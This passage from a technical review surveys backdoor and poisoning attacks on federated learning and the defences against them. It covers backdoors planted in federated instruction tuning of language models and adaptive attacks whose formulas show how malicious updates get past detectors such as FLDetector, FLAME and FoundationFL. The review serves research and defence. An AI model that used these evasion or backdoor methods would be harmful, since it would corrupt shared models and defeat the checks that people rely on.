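| Where the poison is | What clients send | Plain average | Median, trimmed mean or Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in two clients | eighteen send 0, two send 10 | 1 | 0 |
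| Spread evenly | all send about 1 | 1 | about 1 |

When poisoned data is spread evenly across clients, no client stands out, and discarding any of them does not remove the backdoor. The theorems on robust aggregation rules offer no protection either, because they only guarantee a result near the average of the honest clients' updates, which here already contains the backdoor.

Aggregation can make a backdoor clearer. Suppose each of 25 updates contains the same backdoor signal of size 1 and independent noise of size 5. Averaging them leaves the signal at 1 but reduces the noise to 1. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) models backdoors as a signal that accumulates across clients and proposes tracking it with a signal-to-noise ratio. When less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, with the poisoned examples spread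 across clients, the attack success rate exceeded 85% and performance on the main task was largely intact. The study covers triggers that an attacker inserts and natural triggers, which are features already in the data that happen to act as triggers. It found defences against malicious clients ineffective in both cases.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give results for individual rules. They split four question-answering datasets evenly among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. The backdoor made the model add a malicious link to its answer. They tested four kinds of trigger on each dataset, including inserted words and a biblical writing style, for a total of 16 combinations. The main experiment appears to use Vicuna-7B. The averages in the table are calculated from the published results.

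| Defence | Average attack success, % | Combinations above 90%, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 13 |
| FreqFed | 83.0 | 13 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7 | 13 |
| Krum | 80.6 | 12 |
| Median | 77.1 | 12 |
| FoundationFL | 68.4 | 8 |
| GraCeFul, on each client separately | 20.1 | 1 |
| ProtegoFed | 0.0 | 0 |

The first five defences after "None" filter or combine whole updates, and the last two filter training examples. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before applying a standard robust rule, has the best average of the first five, but it had almost no effect in half of the combinations.

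The few successes of the update filters look erratic. On one dataset, the biblical-style backdoor worked 99.3% of the time without a defence and at most 20.3% with any of the five. On another, the same trigger succeeded 22.1% of the time under the median and 99.6% under the trimmed mean, although the two rules should behave similarly when no client stands out. Variation between training runs may explain this. Larger models were no safer. Without a defence, one of the word triggers succeeded between 78% and 99% of the time on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

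ProtegoFed removes poisoned examples before training starts. Each client computes a gradient for each of its examples, using only the B matrix of one adapter in the last layer. It converts the gradients into frequencies, much as image compression does with pixels, and groups examples with similar results. Backdoor examples tend to form their own group, because they all train the model to produce the same output. The client sends the centre of its largest group to the server, which groups the clients' centres and returns the centre of the largest group. Each client then regroups its examples and keeps those in the same group as that centre.

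The defence uses the gradient for B because training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values. The gradient for A is the transpose of B multiplied by the gradient for the full matrix, so at the start it is zero for every example and cannot separate clean examples from poisoned ones. On one dataset, ProtegoFed found every poisoned example with B and only 37% of them with A.

The exchange between clients matters most when some clients hold far more poisoned data than others. In a test where most of a client's data could be poisoned, the method found about half of the poisoned examples without the shared centre and nearly all with it. The method fails if most of the data on every client is poisoned, because the largest group is then the poisoned one.

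The filter reduced accuracy by less than 1 point when no examples were poisoned, but it can still remove many clean examples. On one dataset with very unevenly distributed poison, it found 98% of the poisoned examples, but its F1 score of 67.9 implies that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues also tested an attack designed to avoid the filter. The filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even with no defence, so the attack was too weak to show how the method would perform against a competent attacker who knows about it.

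Filtering by client is still useful when some clients are also malicious, because a malicious client can skip the cleaning step. With 40% malicious clients and poisoned data on the honest ones too, the backdoor succeeded 40.3% of the time under ProtegoFed alone, about 98% of the time under FreqFed alone, and never under both. ProtegoFed's cleaning step keeps the backdoor out of honest updates, so malicious updates stand out again and FreqFed can remove them.

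### Whether the image rankings carry over

No two of these studies test the same set of rules on the same task. The table lists the rules each study tested on language models, excluding its own new defence.

| Study | Model in the main comparison | Clients and malicious share | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egger and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 12, 25% | trimmed mean |
| Li, Cai and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 | 7, 29% | Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLTrust |
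| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 | 10, 30% | median, trimmed mean, Krum, DnC, FoolsGold, Residual |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-3.5-Mini | 15, 20% | median, geometric median, DnC, ClippedClustering |
| Zhao, Hu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 25, none (10% of data poisoned) | Krum, median, trimmed mean, FreqFed, FoundationFL |

Ye and colleagues compare the most rules (six), and Zhao, Hu and colleagues test the most combinations of data and attack. Both comparisons are far smaller than FLPoison's grid. The two studies also measure different kinds of harm, so their results cannot be merged into one ranking.

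The results give little reason to assume that defences rank the same on language models as on images. FLTrust had the best accuracy in FLPoison, but FoolsGold beat it in three of the four settings that Li, Cai and colleagues tested. Multi-Krum was second only to FLTrust in *XFED* but came last on language models. DnC did well in FLPoison, but on language models it went from almost perfect protection to the worst result in the table when the subject of the honest clients' data changed from medicine to maths.

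Differences between honest clients' data also affect defences when language models are fine-tuned. ClippedClustering performed best in its inventors' image comparisons but weakened on non-IID data, and it showed the same pattern in their language-model experiment. In language models, clients' data can differ in subject rather than in the share of each class.

A fairer test would apply one set of rules to the same model and clients, and measure lost accuracy, unsafe answers and backdoors together. FedSecurity, a 2024 benchmark cited by Cai and colleagues, could be a starting point. It covers attacks and defences, and includes federated language models.

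## Audits of how defences are evaluated

The inventors of a defence usually choose the data, the attacks and the number of clients for its first test, and those choices can decide the result. Khan and colleagues examined 50 defence papers for choices that favour the defence, then retested three defences under harder conditions. Their work extends *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, a smaller 2023 paper by four of the five researchers, which used one defence as its case study.

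### Six pitfalls in fifty papers

Khan and colleagues call the 50 papers "top-tier" but give no search terms or selection criteria. They cite several of the papers only as preprints, and one, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, is mainly about attacks. The percentages below therefore describe these 50 papers and may not hold for the whole field.

| Pitfall | How common | Proposed remedy |
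|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | about 30% used only MNIST | Tasks of varying difficulty, including text and data from real users |
| IID data | about 50% | Natural or uneven splits |
| Slow training algorithm | about 40% used FedSGD | A faster algorithm such as FedAvg |
| Small federations | 76% had no cross-device test | Large federations, with the costs of computing and storage counted |
| Weak attacks | about 40% | The strongest published attacks, plus an adaptive one |
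| One overall score | 96% | Accuracy for each client and each class |

The 30% figure for MNIST looks wrong. In the paper's list, only 6 of the 50 works (12%) used MNIST alone, and another 29 used it alongside other datasets. MNIST makes up a little over a quarter of the dataset choices in the list, so the 30% may be a share of choices rather than of papers.

### How a pitfall changes a verdict

Khan and colleagues retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. In FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from its last one and the change in the shared model, then removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training, then removes the malicious clients and replays the training with estimated updates, only occasionally asking clients for real ones. In most tests,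 20% of clients ran the Fang attack.

The choice of dataset strongly affected the results. With FedAvg, the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by at most 2 points on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. FLDetector detected every malicious client on slightly altered versions of MNIST and Fashion MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where honest clients differ more. FedRecover raised an MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%, but its recovered models remained 11 points below the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10.

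Results also depend on how researchers split the data among clients, even when the splits are all called non-IID. Several attack and defence papers divide clients into one group per class and send a set fraction of each class's examples to its group. Each honest client then has the same mix of classes as the others in its group, whereas a Dirichlet split gives every client a different mix. On Fashion MNIST under attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from 84% to 75% as the group split became more uneven. With the Dirichlet split, it fell from 80% to 59% as the parameter alpha was lowered from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the split more uneven.

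The evidence on training algorithms is less convincing. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, but only from 98% to 96% over 50 rounds of FedAvg. Khan and colleagues conclude that fast training gives the attacker less time. However, they had tuned FedAvg for higher accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that local steps make honest updates more similar on IID data but can make sign flipping more harmful. Testing both algorithms would therefore be better than switching to the faster one.

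For the large-scale test, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. The Fang attack had no effect on plain averaging below a certain malicious share, which the paper gives as 5% in one place and 2% in another. Khan and colleagues conclude in the section's heading that plain averaging is robust at a large scale, but this is an example of the weak-attack pitfall. At a 2% share, at least one malicious client takes part in about 64% of rounds, and a single malicious client could ruin a plain average by sending an enormous update. The Fang attack keeps its updates modest because it is meant to get past robust rules.

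A defence can also look better than it is when an evaluation omits a simple baseline. In one experiment, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy after asking clients for 40 rounds of real updates, while retraining from scratch without the malicious clients reached about 80% with the same 40 rounds. Retraining also needed less storage than a FedRecover-style method, which took about 200 GB for 1,000 rounds on MNIST.

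The last pitfall is relying on overall accuracy when classes differ in size. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% when it had all the data, which made it seem more robust. But the average of the ten class accuracies was only 27%. Overall accuracy had risen because the one large class, which the attack harmed less, dominated the score.

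### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

An attacker who can choose will use whatever attack works best, so a defence's robustness is its accuracy under the worst feasible attack. A benchmark can measure only the worst result on its list:

lowest accuracy over all feasible attacks ≤ lowest accuracy over the attacks on the list

Testing a defence against a list of feasible attacks can overstate its robustness but never understate it, because an attack missing from the list may do more damage. The gap between measured and actual robustness widens during development, because developers who watch their results on the list will drop designs that fail on it.

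Results for ClippedClustering in *XFED* illustrate this. On shopping records from 100 clients, a list of ALIE, PoisonedFL and MPAF would suggest that the rule never loses more than 4.9 points. Adding Min-Sum raises the worst loss to 33.8 points, Min-Max raises it to 48.0, and *XFED*'s own attack raises it to 68.9. (*XFED* abbreviates the rule to CC. The figures given earlier for centered clipping in that experiment, an average loss of 30.6 points and a largest loss of 68.9, are in fact ClippedClustering's.)

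An adaptive attack starts from what the defence measures. One small change was enough to get malicious updates past SignGuard in *Blades*, for example. Against FLDetector, Khan and colleagues had each malicious client compute the server's prediction of its next update and send

malicious update = predicted update + P

where P points in a harmful direction and is as long as the average prediction error. The table shows the results with 20% malicious clients, in percent.

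| Dataset | Malicious clients missed, FedSGD | Honest clients removed, FedSGD | Malicious clients missed, FedAvg | Honest clients removed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 45 | 100 | 1 |
| Fashion MNIST | 30 | 62 | 100 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33 | 35 | 67 | 17 |
| FEMNIST | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

FLDetector had detected every malicious client on altered MNIST under the ordinary attack, so its perfect score there depended on the attack. The table does not show how much damage the undetected clients did, and the paper does not report the model's accuracy under this attack. An update close to the server's prediction may be nearly harmless.

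In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked the newer defences FLAME, FLDetector, centered clipping and MDAM. In MDAM, clients send momentum, and the server averages it over the group of K − M clients with the smallest maximum distance between any two members.

Despite the title, the attack learns only one number. For a backdoor, the attacker mixes a poisoned update with an honest one:

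malicious update = poisoned + γ × (honest − poisoned)

The mixture is the full backdoor at γ = 0 and an honest update at γ = 1. A short search finds the smallest γ at which the mixture's distance from every honest update is at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. Suppose the poisoned update is 5. If honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the mixture can be at most 1.3, so γ is 0.94 and almost nothing of the backdoor remains. If they send −2, 0.5, 1.8 and 4.0, the mixture can be as high as 4.0, so γ is 0.25 and about three quarters of the backdoor remains.

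The table gives the percentage of backdoor attacks that succeed against FLAME when 5% of clients are malicious. The comparison attack is DBA, which splits its trigger among clients.

| Dataset | DBA | New attack, rule and honest updates unknown | New attack, both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | 66 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 50 | 75 |
| FEMNIST | 19 | 74 | 89 |

FLAME would have seemed nearly immune on Fashion MNIST if it had been tested only against DBA. *BackFed* later found that a plain fixed trigger also beat FLAME on CIFAR-10, so a tailored attack may not be necessary. MDAM did better on Fashion MNIST, where it held the success rate of every version of the attack to about 1% with up to 10% malicious clients, but the rate rose to between 45% and 99% when 20% of clients were malicious.

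Yang and colleagues report a result for centered clipping, but the rule they describe, in which the server shortens each update towards zero, is norm bounding. Centered clipping limits each update's distance from the previous round's result. If their code follows the description, their result is evidence about norm bounding. With a bound of 10 and 10% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to between 11% and 14% when the attacker knew the bound. A bound of 0.1 kept accuracy on Fashion MNIST at 73% or more even with 20% malicious clients, but with the same bound the model reached only 12% on CIFAR-10 without any attack.

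### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most strong attacks need malicious clients to pool their data or send matching updates, which on phones requires a server to direct them. *XFED* (2026) removes this requirement. Malware infects many devices, and each copy works alone, using only its own device's data and the shared models that device receives. It has no information about the aggregation rule.

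Each malicious client first trains normally and obtains an honest new model, w. It then sends

w − μ × w / ‖w‖

which shrinks every parameter towards zero in the same proportion. All clients start the round from the same shared model, so their new models are similar and the malicious ones all push in nearly the same direction. This probably explains why they do not need to communicate.

The size of the push, μ, must be large enough to do harm but small enough to look normal. For each parameter of the shared model, the client takes the median change over recent rounds (eight by default) and adds λ times the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. It sets μ to the length of the vector of these sums. If a model has one parameter that recently changed by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the median is 1.1 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1. With the default λ of 4, μ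 is 1.5, and a client whose honest value is 10 sends 8.5.

*XFED* tests plain averaging and nine defences on six datasets. The table shows attack impact, in points, when 20% of clients are malicious, based on average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. The last column covers runs in which the server picks 1% of 10,000 clients each round.

| Rule | MNIST, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 50 clients | Shopping, 100 clients | Shopping, 10,000 clients |
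|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| ClippedClustering | 80.1 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 28.4 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 29.9 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 52.9 | 71.0 |
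| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

Only FLTrust remains robust in every test. Two older defences, median and Multi-Krum, lose far less accuracy on MNIST than the newer filters that group clients. *XFED* recommends FLTrust where the server can collect a root dataset. Otherwise it recommends Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. At exactly 20%, Multi-Krum lost 40 points of accuracy in the large federation.

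Without an attack, each of the ten rules is exactly 0.25 points more accurate with 10,000 clients than with 100. Plain averaging goes from 74.82% to 75.07%, for example, and the median from 72.14% to 72.39%. Ten separate training runs would not all differ by the same amount, so one set of figures was probably derived from the other. The attack impacts depend on these baselines, so the 10,000-client results need rerunning before anyone relies on them.

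Some results for rival attacks have a similar problem. On Fashion MNIST, the reported impacts of Min-Max, Fang and ALIE on plain averaging, the median and Multi-Krum are the same to two decimals for two different networks. Nine such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the claim that the new attack beats older ones depends partly on these results.

Three of the defences may also differ from their published versions. *XFED* describes ClippedClustering with a fixed clipping limit, whereas Li and colleagues set the limit to the median length of past updates. It describes FLAME as removing updates far from the shared model, without the published version's grouping by angle or added noise. It describes FreqFed as tracking how often clients change each parameter, but the original transforms updates into frequency components. If the code matches these descriptions, the large losses were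 measured on variants of the three defences.

The general idea remains plausible because PoisonedFL had already defeated most defences without access to the rule or any honest update. Its clients do, however, share one direction chosen in advance.

Two smaller experiments in *XFED* are useful for anyone designing a test. One varies λ on MNIST. At λ = 4 the attack costs SignGuard 81 points, but at λ = 100 it costs only 4.5, because the updates have become conspicuous. A benchmark with that setting would have rated SignGuard highly. (The loss under plain averaging also falls, from 81 points to 10, which is odd for a rule that filters nothing.)

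The other experiment tests FLTrust with an unrepresentative root dataset, a case that FLPoison's main results leave out. The root dataset has 100 shopping records, and the bias is the fraction of those records drawn from a single class.

| Bias | Accuracy without attack | Attack impact | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 8.8 | 65.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 10.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 17.1 | 43.1 |

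Even with the most biased root dataset, FLTrust was more accurate under attack than plain averaging, which had an accuracy of about 7%. But an operator with a poor root dataset would lose 14 percentage points of accuracy even without an attack.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Defenders reply that many of these attackers know more or control more clients than any real attacker could. The objection is reasonable, because testing against an infeasible attack can make a defence look worse than it is. The strongest version of Yang and colleagues' attack uses every honest client's update, which an attacker could get only by intercepting traffic from all of them or breaking into the server. Khan and colleagues point out that 20% of the Stack Overflow federation is more than 60,000 devices, and *XFED* itself argues that nobody could keep 200,000 phones coordinated.

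The objection about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Yang and colleagues' attack still beat FLAME when the attacker knew neither the rule nor any honest client's update, and *XFED*'s attacker knows even less. Infected devices can also act together without communicating, because they all run the same program with the same settings, which the attacker coordinates before training starts.

*XFED* disputes the conclusion it attributes to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that plain averaging alone protects real federations. But it tests no malicious share below 1%, which is far above the shares they consider realistic, and it does not test norm bounding, the rule they recommend. Attacks do less damage when a smaller share of clients is malicious. In the 10,000-client federation, SignGuard's loss falls from about 73 points at a 20% share to 22 at 5%. The results therefore do not settle the dispute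 about the largest federations and are more relevant to small ones.

How realistic an attack needs to be depends on the purpose of the test. If a rule's inventors claim that it withstands any attacker with fewer than half the clients, an attack with 20% of clients and full knowledge is a fair test of that claim, however unlikely the attack is in practice. But an operator cannot use the result to estimate how much accuracy they should expect to lose.

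### Can old rules do the job?

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) propose to end the cycle of new rules and new attacks by strengthening the median and the trimmed mean. In their method, FoundationFL, the server adds copies of one client's update before it applies either rule. The copies make the set of updates less varied, which should make it harder for malicious updates to pass as normal ones.

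To choose the update, the server lists the highest value that any client proposes for each parameter, and does the same for the lowest. Each client's score is the distance from its update to the nearer of these two lists:

score(i) = min(‖uᵢ − u_max‖, ‖uᵢ − u_min‖)

The server picks the highest-scoring update and adds K/2 copies of it. With updates of −2, 0.5, 1.8, 4.0 and −3, 0.5 is farthest from both extremes. Adding two copies of it leaves the median at 0.5 and moves the trimmed mean from 0.1 to 0.26, a little closer to the honest average of 1.075.

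The reported gains on real models are much larger. Fang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on six datasets. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The first two columns give accuracy, and the last gives the success rate of a scaled-up backdoor attack, all in percent. GAS, a 2023 method, splits updates into pieces and scores clients on each piece.

| Rule | No attack | Fang attack on the trimmed mean | Backdoor success |
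|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78 | 17 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 75 | 21 | 96 |
| GAS with trimmed mean | 75 | 10 | 93 |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 78 | 75 | 2 |
| Median | 75 | 16 | 96 |
| FoundationFL with median | 77 | 76 | 2 |

On MNIST, FoundationFL also kept errors at or below 12% with 45% malicious clients, and it worked with 1,000 clients, 30% of them drawn per round. By default the server is given the number of malicious clients, but FoundationFL performed nearly as well when the server had to estimate that number.

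The method may fail against an attacker who has studied it. The server can select a malicious update, because an update that is extreme upwards in some parameters and downwards in others is far from both lists. Suppose there are two parameters, and four honest clients send (0, 0), (0, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). A malicious client that sends (1, −1) gets a score of 1.1, while the best honest score is 1.005, so the server copies the malicious update. The trimmed mean for the first parameter then rises from 0.03 to 0.42.

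Fang and colleagues' own experiments show that the server sometimes makes bad selections. When it used only the selected update on MNIST, the error rose from 8% to 91% under the version of the Fang attack designed for Krum. The error was also 91% under the scaled backdoor, which worked every time. With the trimmed mean added, FoundationFL withstood both attacks. It also withstood the version of the Fang attack designed for the trimmed mean, which raises some parameters and lowers others. The weakness may therefore matter less on a real network than in the example. Counting how often the server copied a malicious update would help settle this.

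The paper calls two of its attacks adaptive, but both come from the 2019 paper *A Little Is Enough*, and neither targets the selection step. Fang and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot know the added updates because the server is secure. Yet they also assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, which is enough to work out which update the server will copy. The convergence proofs do not show that the method withstands such an attacker, because they assume that the server generates the added updates from clean data, which the method doesn't have.

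Splitting the data by group may also help the defences. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, half of the images in each class go to that class's own group of clients. Two random images from one client then share a class 28% of the time, about as often as with an alpha of 0.4. But with 100 clients in ten groups, each client has about nine others with the same mix of classes, which makes honest updates easier to recognise.

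The experiments suggest that adding a new step before an old rule can work better than some more complicated designs. They don't support a clear no to the title's question, because the old rules in the table failed without the new step, and FoundationFL with a median is a new function of the clients' updates, just as bucketing followed by Krum is. Norm bounding is a better example of an old rule that may be enough, at least for large federations with very few attackers.

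HMP-GAE, the 2026 defence for language models, is a useful comparison because it relies on a new neural network instead of an old rule. Its published results omit two baselines, plain averaging and attack-free training, so readers cannot tell whether a competing defence scored poorly because of the attack or because it was badly tuned. Fang and colleagues report both baselines, so their large gains are easier to interpret than HMP-GAE's lead of about 1 point.

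Their comparison leaves out FLTrust, which is understandable because it needs a root dataset, but it also leaves out DnC and norm bounding, which do not need one. They varied the number of copies, FoundationFL's main setting, and found that anything from 10% to 60% of the number of clients worked. But they kept GAS at its inventors' recommended setting, which may not have suited these tasks and could account for some of its poor results. The main tables in both papers lack error bars.

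### What literature surveys add

Khan and colleagues' survey sorts defences by how they process updates, what information the server has, and when in training they act. Most of the defences run on the server and evaluate updates before aggregation. FedRecover was the only one surveyed that repaired a model after training by estimating updates, so that approach has been little explored.

Some surveys also run experiments. *SoK* tests all 17 defences it covers, while Khan and colleagues test three of the many they classify. The earlier *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by whether they act at the client, at the server or on the channel between them, and its subtitle lists an experimental study. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* covers a much wider field and reports other people's results.

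Surveys that don't run tests often repeat the claims of a defence's inventors. Khan and colleagues write that Cronus, in which clients send predictions instead of parameters, reduces the risk of poisoning, but they do not test this. They also present CRFL as a defence with certified robustness. Such a certificate covers only attacks within stated limits, and in FLPoison, backdoors succeeded more often under CRFL than under plain averaging on CIFAR-10.
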